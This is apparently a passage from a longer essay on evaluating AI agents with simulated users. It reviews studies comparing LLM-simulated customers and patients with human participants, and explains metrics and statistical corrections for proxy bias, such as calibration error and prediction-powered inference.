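In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants played the customers in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, reading the customer's goal in a panel beside the chat window. When they thought the task was over, they typed a stop command and answered a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, producing 495 conversations and letting the researchers compare participants with one another.

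The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. Eighteen were proprietary, nine had open weights, and four were specially trained to imitate users or sound human. Every run used GPT-5.2 as the agent and the same checking program, so any difference in success beyond chance came from the operator.

A language model also graded how well each person had played the part and answered the survey, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that passed. People could fail for ignoring the instructions or inventing facts such as a user ID. In a sample of 51 conversations, the grader rejected 15, while one of the researchers would have rejected 11. The filter removes careless participants, but their transcripts look much like those of real customers who misread their own orders. Filtering therefore probably raises the human success rate a little and makes the simulators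 look more accurate than they would if compared with everyone who took part.

### The Dice score, calibration error and User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues measured the operator's behaviour along four dimensions:

- **Communication style:** the length of messages, politeness, repetition and the use of dashes.
- **Information pattern:** how much the user writes in the first two messages, and how many order numbers, email addresses and similar details each message contains.
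- **Clarification:** expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, and objections such as "are you sure?".
- **Error reaction:** frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each dimension covers several measures, which a program counts using word lists and search patterns. For each measure, the Dice score compares the simulator's value, M, with people's value, H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

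The score for each measure is twice the smaller of the simulated users' and people's values, divided by the sum of the two and multiplied by 100, so equal values score 100. GPT-4o, playing the customer, used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, and people used one in 15.3%. The score is therefore 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 47.6. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 6.7. A dimension's score is the average of its measures' scores.

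Because the Dice score depends on the ratio of the two values, small differences in rare behaviours can change it a lot. A simulator that shows frustration in 2% of messages when people do so in 1% scores 66.7, the same as one that is polite in 60% of messages when people are polite in 30%. The score also compares only averages. If half of all customers were polite in every message and the other half never were, a simulator that was polite in half of its messages would score 100 without resembling any of them.

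Calibration error concerns the agent's success. Zhou and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the simulators and used it to sort the tasks into five groups of similar difficulty. Within each group, they took the gap between the agent's success with one simulator and with people. They then averaged the gaps, ignoring their direction and giving more weight to larger groups:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_people(b)|

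Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total number of tasks. Suppose half the hairdresser's jobs are easy and half are hard. With a simulated hairdresser, an agent completes 90% of the easy jobs and 30% of the hard ones. With a real hairdresser, it completes 70% of the easy jobs and 50% of the hard ones. Both averages are 60%, so the proxy bias is zero, but the calibration error is 20 points. The calibration error can be larger than the proxy bias but never smaller, because gaps in opposite directions cancel only in the bias.

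Finally, the simulating models rated the agent in the same survey as the participants, and their ratings received a score out of 100 for how close they were to people's. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six parts:

USI = [style + information + clarification + reaction + ratings + 100 × (1 − ECE)] / 6

### What the index shows and hides

The simulator with the highest index was DeepSeek-V3.1, at 76.0. When the researchers compared one group of people with another, they got 92.7. The table gives both, along with three other simulators, and shows calibration error in percentage points:

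| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
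| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index scores of the 31 simulators but the smallest calibration error, which is no larger than the error between groups of people. It would be a better choice than DeepSeek-V3.1 for estimating how often the agent succeeds, even though it writes much less like a person. The index is a poor guide to proxy bias because it gives equal weight to politeness and to success. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting its parts separately.

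The 8.1-point difference between groups of people also shows how much of any calibration error may be due to chance. Each group attempted each task only once, so even two equally able groups would get somewhat different results. GPT-4o's error of 9.6 points is close to that level, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's error of 33.9 points is far above it.

More capable models were not consistently better at playing customers. GPT-5.1 had a higher index than GPT-4o (73.5), but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.2 and 61.7, well below Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.7). Replacing the simulator's model with a newer one therefore won't necessarily make the test more realistic.

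### Why the agent did better with simulators

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when the users were people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators. The highest rate was 77.8%, a proxy bias of about +14 points.

Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated customers as an "easy mode" for agents because they volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely get annoyed. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent couldn't find the account. The person then tried a user ID and, when asked which order it was, replied "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same name and postcode in full sentences, and later gave the item, order number and refund method in one message. GPT-4o needed three messages,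 compared with eight for the person.

This is a reasonable explanation, but the study did not test it by changing one behaviour at a time. Giving the order number early clearly helps an agent, but it is less clear that saying "please" does. The evidence on how users react to errors is particularly weak because the program counts certain words anywhere in the conversation. A customer who writes "I'd like the red one instead" counts as changing approach even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

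The agent did worse with all four specially trained models than with people. Naous and colleagues, who trained one of these models, UserLM-8b, had considered the lower scores it produced more realistic. Zhou and colleagues, who compared the models with people, attribute the low success rates to the models' difficulty following complicated role-play instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes started a conversation as if it were the shop's employee. It also expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and included nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did.

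The explanation fits UserLM-8b well, since its training used vague summaries of a goal and τ-bench supplies a detailed one. It also fits HumanLM-opinion, which had the lowest index (46.9). It is less convincing for CoSER-8B, whose index of 67.2 is higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and whose calibration error was only 10.9 points. A simulator that lowers an agent's score isn't necessarily closer to people, because it may be confusing the agent in ways that people don't.

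### A more human persona that made the simulation worse

One possible remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a persona prompt based on their own findings. They instructed the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

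| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
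| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

With the persona, the simulator's politeness, timing of information and requests for clarification became closer to people's. But it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and it showed less emotion even though it was prompted to show frustration. The index fell by 6.3 points.

Most of the fall came from error reactions and calibration error. The change in error reactions looks worse than it is, because these behaviours are rare. A drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% is only about one message in 170, but it reduces that measure's Dice score from 100 to 70. The rise in calibration error from 18 to 29 points matters more to an evaluator. It doesn't show whether the agent now did too well or too badly, and some of the rise may be chance because there were only 50 tasks.

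*RealUserSim* reports the same tendency to exaggerate, which it calls "Directive Amplification". It finds that models take handwritten instructions about behaviour to unnatural extremes, and that these extremes vary greatly between models. A persona that works with one simulator may therefore fail with another. To address this, *RealUserSim* derives the instructions from real conversations, extracting 7,275 behavioural profiles from more than 14,000 conversations in WildChat.

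### What counts as success

The surveys also showed that people often disagreed with the checking program about whether the agent had succeeded. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. In 33% of those it marked as successes, people said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program, which requires an exact match with one final state of the database, misses much of what users care about. That is probably part of the explanation, since an agent can solve a customer's problem in a way the benchmark's designers didn't expect. But some participants may also have believed an agent that wrongly reported success, just as the hairdresser might accept a spreadsheet with a duplicate receipt. Reading the disputed conversations would help to distinguish these two explanations and estimate how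 often people accept bad output.

Ratings from simulated users aren't conclusive, because they can differ from people's. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, but it rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and better overall, by 18%.

### Different simulators and different people

The 63.6% figure for people comes from a mostly English-speaking population in one country. *Lost in Simulation* recruited more varied participants and used GPT-4o as the agent, but it covered fewer tasks.

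The researchers first ran all 115 of τ-bench's shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two evaluators could therefore report results nearly 9 points apart for the same agent by choosing different simulators. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in its training data, which would make it an unusually well-informed customer.

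The researchers selected 18 shop tasks for human participants and asked each person to do four. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), using self-reported race and dialect. They recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age group and dialect or country, but only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over.

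| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time across all US participants. It succeeded exactly 50% of the time with simulated customers, because the researchers chose the tasks to produce that average. The overall proxy bias was therefore about +5 points, but it was about −1 point for speakers of Standard American English (50.6% success) and about +11 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), although both groups used the same agent on the same tasks.

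The difference between the two US groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at nearly 19 points. The cause is uncertain, because the researchers selected people by race and dialect together and did not require them to type in their dialect. Differences between countries were not significant.

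Participants also reported how familiar they were with AI tools, but the paper uses the answers only as a statistical control and gives no success rates by level of familiarity. It therefore doesn't show whether the simulator was less accurate for people new to AI, which would be more relevant to the hairdresser than differences by nationality.

Changing the simulator's prompt reduced calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling GPT-4o to be less polite lowered the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for SAE speakers. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

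### Do simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks?

*Lost in Simulation* reports that simulated users make an agent look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. The result for the hardest tasks depends on how the paper defines difficulty, so it may not reassure readers who worry that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities.

The researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from none to five, and picked three tasks from each level. On the hardest tasks, the agent failed all five simulated runs. With US participants as customers, it completed these tasks 30.8% of the time, so the researchers count the simulation as underestimating its success rate by 30.8 percentage points.

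When the simulated success rate is 0%, the rate with people can only be the same or higher, so simulation can only match or underestimate it. Some tasks also score 0% through bad luck. If the agent's true success rate with simulated customers is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Because of regression to the mean, another five runs with the same simulated customer would probably include at least one success.

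Using separate runs to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success would have prevented the problem. The paper does not report doing this, and it describes both the sorting and the calibration measure in terms of the same kind of five-run success rate. The problem also occurs at the other end of the scale, where a task with five successes in five runs can only look harder with people. This weakens the related finding that simulation overestimates success on the easiest tasks in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

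The share of the gap due to the sorting depends on how common easy and hard tasks are. If all true success rates from 0% to 100% are equally common, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true success rate of (k + 1)/7. If the frequency of tasks is instead proportional to their true success rate, the expected rate is (k + 2)/8. The second assumption implies an average success rate of about 67%, close to the 67.8% that GPT-4o achieved on the full set.

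| Result of the five runs | Expected in new runs, all rates equally common | Expected in new runs, easier tasks more common | US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 (hardest tasks) | 14% | 25% | 30.8% |
| 3 of 5 (moderate tasks) | 57% | 62.5% | 39.0% |

Under these assumptions, the gap on the hardest tasks shrinks from 31 points to 17 or 6. It would stay close to 31 if the benchmark contained many tasks at which the simulated customer always fails, for instance because it consistently misreads the instructions. The paper doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. The gap on the moderate tasks hardly changes, from 21 points to between 18 and 24, so that half of the claim still holds despite the objection. But each level contains only three tasks, and three others might have given a different result.

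The sorting of tasks into levels is unstable. If all success rates are equally common, repeating the five runs without changing anything would move about 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level. In one of the paper's checks, the researchers made the simulated customer less polite and ran the tasks again, and 11 tasks moved. These moves may therefore be due to chance, although the researchers take them as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. The small changes in calibration error that followed the new prompts may be due to chance for the same reason.

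The abstract of *Lost in Simulation*, as published at a conference in July 2026, still includes the finding about the hardest tasks. The data support a weaker claim, that people sometimes succeed with an agent on tasks where five simulated attempts have all failed. The calibration errors are also somewhat overstated, since the hardest level alone contributes about a third of the 15.1 points reported for US participants. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem by averaging difficulty over 31 simulators, so a few unlucky runs with one simulator made little difference to how they grouped a task.

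### Who caused the failures

An agent can have the same success rate with people and with a simulator but fail for different reasons. The researchers behind *Lost in Simulation* read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

| Who played the customer | Agent at fault | Customer at fault | Both at fault | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
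| A language model | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |

When the users were people, they were the most common cause of failure. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend most of the effort on the agent's mistakes, and might never learn that the agent should check what the customer means. The exact shares are uncertain, because with 45 conversations in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in user-caused failures runs from about 2 to 42 percentage points. Responsibility is also partly a matter of opinion. If the hairdresser doesn't mention that receipts marked F are private and the agent doesn't ask, either could be blamed.

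The simulated customer was also at fault far more often here than in τ-bench's failed airline conversations, where the developers found a rate of 2–4%. The tasks differed and the judges may have been stricter, but 40% is high enough that an evaluator should read some failed conversations before blaming the agent.

### Members of the public with medical questions

Shopping requires no specialist knowledge, so neither τ-bench study tests how well a simulator imitates ignorance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came much closer to testing this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten descriptions of a patient at home, with symptoms, habits and medical history. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they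 had considered. Seven doctors helped to write the cases and set the correct answers.

The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each group contributed 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the three models. In a further test, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, telling it that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and should use lay language.

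| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

Simulated patients overestimated people's performance by at least 26 points for naming a condition and at least 13 for choosing care. Their score for naming a condition was still much closer to people's than the models' solo score was, but their score for choosing care was no closer. People with a language model did no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions, so a test with simulated patients alone would not have shown that the chatbots gave these people no measurable benefit.

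The simulated patients also failed to show which cases people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 100 points higher on one case than on another for choosing care, people scored only 20 to 33 points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores were unrelated to people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real participants varied much more, so running the same simulated patient more often would have added little information about people.

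People's success dropped at two points, when they described the case to the model and when they used its suggestions to answer. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with people, compared with 94.7% when it read the whole case. Even when a model named the right condition, people often left it out of their answer. The models suggested about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

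To match these people, a simulated novice would have to leave out a symptom that seems unimportant and then fail to recognise the right suggestion among several wrong ones. GPT-4o by itself named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases, so its medical knowledge is a likely reason why the simulated patients did too well. They may also have described their symptoms more completely than people did, and Bean and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

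Some participants behaved in ways that a persona prompt would be unlikely to produce. Several asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One seems to have withheld some information to test the model's suggestions against it.

The study used models from 2024 that only gave advice, so its percentages don't apply to current agents. Better models may ask about missing symptoms and explain their suggestions more clearly. The comparison is still the most useful of the three for judging novice personas, because the human participants lacked the specialist knowledge that the simulator was told not to use.

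### What role-play from a written goal leaves out

In both τ-bench studies, participants got their goals from written instructions. In one of the shop tasks, a customer's card has only $1,131 left for an order of more than $1,160. The instructions list what the customer wants to do, in order of preference: split the payment, cancel the most expensive item, switch everything to the cheapest options, or cancel the order. A real customer with this problem might not have thought beyond the first option.

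A participant can overlook part of such a page or describe it badly, but is unlikely to misunderstand their own aim. In the receipts example, this would be like giving someone a sheet with the dates of the tax year and the meaning of the letter F, and asking them to pass these on to an agent. The test would measure how well people pass on facts that someone else has chosen as important, but the hairdresser doesn't know in the first place that the tax year matters.

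Neither study selected participants for inexperience with shopping or AI, and neither gave them much opportunity to quit as a real customer would. The participants were paid, and the instructions in *Lost in Simulation* told them to complete every request. They also lost nothing if the agent returned the wrong item, so they had less reason than a real customer to check what it had done.

Simulators may overstate how well agents perform even more when the operators are real novices, who would probably leave out more and notice less. But role-play can also make participants do worse than real users would. A participant who has just read that the card is nearly empty might forget it, while a real customer wouldn't, and this may explain some of the failures that the researchers attributed to users. Real customers can also change their minds and be happy with a result that the checking program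 would reject.

Bean and colleagues reduced one of these problems by including irrelevant details in every case, so participants had to decide which symptoms to mention. An evaluator could do the same with the receipts by giving participants the folder, a description of the hairdresser's week and a letter from the tax office, and letting them work out what the agent needs to know.

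## Estimating a proxy's bias and correcting it with a few human participants

Even with such materials ready, an evaluator can probably afford only a few dozen hairdressers. That is too few to test an agent on hundreds of jobs, but it may be enough to estimate a cheap proxy's bias and correct its result. Simple calculations done beforehand show which behaviours missing from the proxy could matter most, and therefore what to record when the hairdressers take part.

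### A proxy that never quits

Suppose an operator has the same chance, h, of quitting at each exchange with the agent, and that quitting always means failure. If a task takes n exchanges and the agent succeeds with probability p when the operator stays to the end, then

success = p × (1 − h)^n

Here are two agents with invented figures and a 5% chance of quitting at each exchange:

| | Success if the operator stays (p) | Exchanges (n) | Success when operators may quit |
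|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 10 | 48% |
| Agent B | 70% | 3 | 60% |

A proxy that never quits puts A ahead by 10 points, but these operators would do 12 points better with B. The proxy overestimates A by 32 points and B by 10. The ranking reverses when (1 − h)^7 falls below 0.7/0.8, which happens when h exceeds about 1.9%, so an evaluator choosing between these agents only needs to know whether h is above or below that threshold.

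The formula assumes that quitting doesn't depend on how well the work is going. People probably quit more often when the agent is doing badly, and some of those sessions would have failed anyway. In the extreme case, operators quit successful sessions only if the number who quit exceeds the number of sessions that would have failed. About 40% of operators quit on A, so A can still succeed at most about 60% of the time. Only 14% quit on B, all from the 30% of sessions that would have failed, so B's success rate stays at 70% and B still comes first.

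### How often people quit

No study appears to measure how often novices give up on an agent at each exchange. The closest figures are from Anthropic, which counted 19% of novices' troubled Claude Code sessions as abandoned, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. If these sessions had about four exchanges, like a typical session, the abandonment rate per exchange was about 5% for novices (1 − 0.81^(1/4)) and 1–2% for the others. At those rates, agent B is better for novices and agent A is slightly better for everyone else. This conversion is rough because sessions in trouble are probably longer than average, and Anthropic counted any failed session without code as abandoned, whether or not the person had given up.

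In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), 12 people used an agent for daily planning and left its last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations (32.4%). Someone who ignores a final question about lunch may already have what they wanted, so this rate measures disengagement rather than failure. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked a chatbot about buying something. Only 18 included a relevant follow-up message, and nobody reported buying the product or giving up on it. People who stopped writing may have bought it elsewhere.

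Even a large difference in the number of messages is hard to interpret. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, compared models in real users' sessions with OpenHands, a coding agent. Among rated sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers interpret this as people abandoning GPT-5 earlier. Users also gave GPT-5 lower ratings, and fewer of its sessions sent code to a shared repository (45% compared with 61%). However, GPT-5 also seemed to misunderstand people less often (18% compared with 28%), so some users may simply have needed fewer messages. This evidence is also ambiguous, because a language model looked for misunderstandings in the users' messages, and people who leave early write fewer complaints.

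Whatever the reason, the ranking changed when real people were involved. GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching task types.

A benchmark can include users who quit, but the evaluator chooses the quitting rate, directly or indirectly. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of shopping agents, impatient, sceptical or efficiency-minded users left early in 27–32% of sessions, and more tolerant users in 12–19%. These rates depend on the user styles the benchmark specifies, so they don't measure how impatient real users such as hairdressers are. They are useful for checking whether an agent keeps its rank when users are impatient.

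A small human study would narrow the range but might not settle the choice between A and B. If 20 hairdressers had 100 exchanges in total and five people quit, the estimate of h would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 11%. That interval still includes the 1.9% at which the ranking reverses.

### Misstated goals and the value of asking

A similar calculation works for misstated goals. Let m be the share of requests that misstate the goal or leave out something essential, and r the share of those that the agent puts right, by asking or by guessing correctly. Then

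success = p × [(1 − m) + m × r]

Suppose agent C asks questions before it starts and agent D guesses. With invented values of p and r, their success rates are as follows:

| Share of goals misstated (m) | Agent C (p = 75%, r = 80%) | Agent D (p = 80%, r = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 80% |
| 10% | 74% | 74% |
| 30% | 71% | 61% |
| 100% | 60% | 16% |

A proxy that states every goal correctly has m = 0, so r drops out of the formula and the agent gains nothing by asking. This proxy ranks D first, although C is better for any group that misstates more than about a tenth of its goals. If the true share of misstated goals is 30%, a proxy that leaves out something essential in every request ranks the two agents correctly but understates C's success by about 10 points and D's by 45. An evaluator might then reject D as useless, although it would succeed with three out of five hairdressers.

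The operator also affects r. If the operator is a script that cannot answer C's questions, and C never recovers from a misstated goal, C's success at m = 30% falls to about 53%, below D's 61%. A simulated user with a list of every missing fact raises r instead.

Questions also give people more opportunities to quit. If both problems occur independently, the formulas combine:

success = p × [(1 − m) + m × r] × (1 − h)^n

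Suppose m = 30% and h = 5%, and that D needs three exchanges while C needs six because it asks questions. Both then succeed about 52% of the time. Whether an agent should ask before it starts therefore depends on m and h, which nobody has measured for novices. Both are zero for a proxy that never misstates a goal and never quits.

This formula assumes that an agent does the rest of the job equally well for every operator. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personas, suggests that this is too simple. It examined 1,230 cases in which an agent scored lower with a persona than with the original request. In 17.1% of these cases, the agent lost points only because of requirements the user never raised. In 59.9%, the agent engaged with the requirements the user raised but failed to meet at least one. Correcting only for omissions would therefore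 miss much of the loss.

In another 11.2% of cases, the user had asked for a draft or a review first, and the checking program counted it as a failure when the agent stopped as requested. If the hairdresser asks to see ten receipts before the agent does the rest, a program that expects all 48 will penalise the agent for obeying. The program would make the same error with human participants, so comparing a proxy with people won't reveal it if both are scored by that program.

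### Adjusting the proxy with a human subset

Instead of estimating each missing behaviour separately, an evaluator can measure their combined effect on success. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a large set of tasks like those the target novices would bring.
2. Run the agent with the proxy on all of them.
3. Choose some of the tasks at random and have recruited novices do them with the same agent.
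4. Use the difference between the two sets of results on those tasks to adjust the proxy's overall result.

Random choice is essential. If people get only the short, tidy jobs, the measured difference may not hold for the rest.

Statisticians call this use of a cheap, related measurement a control variate. The estimate is

people's average on the subset + λ × (proxy's average on all tasks − proxy's average on the subset)

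where λ is a weight, usually between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, this is the same as taking the proxy's overall average and subtracting the proxy bias measured on the subset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for predictions from any machine-learning system, and showed how to calculate intervals that remain valid when the predictions are biased.

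Suppose a simulated hairdresser succeeds on 70% of 1,000 receipt jobs. Real hairdressers try 100 of these jobs, chosen at random, one person per job, with these invented results:

| | Person succeeds | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user succeeds | 50 | 22 | 72 |
| Simulated user fails | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

The estimated proxy bias is 72 − 57 = 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 25. The simulated hairdresser succeeded on 72% of the subset but 70% of all the jobs, so the subset was probably slightly easier than average, and the people's 57% is probably slightly too high. The question is how much to lower it:

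| Method | Estimated success with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user only | 70% | ± 3 points, ignoring bias |
| People only | 57% | ± 9.7 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 55% | ± 10.1 points |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.44) | 56% | ± 9.0 points |

The estimate from simulated users alone looks the most precise but is probably the furthest from the truth. The full correction removes its bias, but the corrected estimate is less precise than one from people alone, because the simulated user and the person got different results on 29 of the 100 jobs. Giving the simulator less weight produces the best estimate, though it is only slightly better than the one from people alone.

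### The best case

The best weight follows from how closely the two results agree from task to task. Let Y be a person's result on a task, F the proxy's, and μ the proxy's average over all tasks. The adjusted result for one task is Z = Y − λ(F − μ). Because F − μ averages zero, Z has the same average as Y for any fixed λ. Its variance is

Var(Z) = σ_Y² + λ²σ_F² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F

where σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the two results and ρ is their correlation. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, which is 0.44 in the example. Putting this back into the equation leaves

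Var(Z) = σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)

The evaluator therefore needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human-tested tasks for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.5, 150 tasks give the same precision as 200 would without the simulator (0.75 × 200), and at 0.9, 38 tasks do (0.19 × 200). This reduction doesn't depend on the size of the bias, so a simulator that always overestimates success by 15 points but correctly identifies the hard tasks is more useful than one that gets the average right but can't predict which tasks people will fail.

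A correlation of 0.9 probably can't be reached if each person attempts a different task. If people's success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks, only a third of the variance in single pass-or-fail results comes from differences between tasks, and the rest is chance. Even a simulator that predicted each task's success rate perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.58 with the individual results, and 133 tasks with the simulator would give as precise an estimate as 200 without it. ChatBench's trained simulator reached 0.63, but for success rates averaged over several people per question. Testing several people on each task raises the correlation, but the extra participants offset much of the saving the method was meant to provide.

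The formula also assumes that the proxy covers many more tasks than the people do. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the factor for a limited number:

1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)

Here, n is the number of tasks that both people and the proxy do, and N is the number that only the proxy does. If people do 150 of a benchmark's 300 tasks and the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 0.875 instead of 0.75, so the estimate is as precise as one from people doing about 171 tasks without the proxy, rather than 200.

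Savings in practice have been modest. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used language models to help estimate which of two chatbots' answers people preferred. They needed up to 12.2% fewer human judgements with an off-the-shelf judging model, and up to 24.8% fewer with one trained on earlier human judgements. A saving of 24.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the model's judgements and people's. These models judged finished answers rather than simulating users, so the savings with simulated novices could be larger or smaller.

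### Comparing two agents

To help compare two agents, the proxy has to predict the difference between them. Chen, Guo and Li show that when people use both agents on the same tasks, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the human difference (A's result minus B's) and the proxy's difference. A simulated hairdresser might correctly predict that faded receipts are hard for both agents, but not that people will get tired of A's questions. Its results could then correlate well with people's for each agent separately and still be of almost no help in choosing between the agents.

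Subtracting one agent's bias from another agent's score can make the estimate less accurate. In the earlier example, the proxy overestimated success by 15 points for agent A and 5 points for agent B, giving them 70% and 65%. If the evaluator tests people only with A and subtracts 15 points from both scores, the estimates become 55% and 50%. Novices succeed 60% of the time with B, so its estimate is now 10 points too low instead of 5 points too high, and A still incorrectly ranks first.

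### When a few participants are too few

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) proposes choosing λ from the data, so that a poor proxy gets little weight. Its claim that the resulting intervals "always improve" on those from human data alone holds for large samples. With few participants, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same scarce results, and errors in that estimate add noise.

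*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for normally distributed results, the method helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human-tested tasks. The threshold is about 0.24 for 20 tasks and 0.5 for six. Pass-or-fail results aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide. On a real dataset of protein structures with a correlation of 0.81, the method needed at least 10 to 20 human-labelled examples, depending on the version, to beat human data alone.

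The intervals can also be too narrow. In the same experiment, one version used all the labelled examples both to choose λ and to estimate the average, and with 20 examples its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The safer version chooses λ on one half of the data, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Training a simulator on recruited novices creates a similar problem, because the simulator will look more accurate on the people it learned from. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) addresses this case with a method that uses the human data both to train the predictor and to correct it, without setting a fixed part aside for training.

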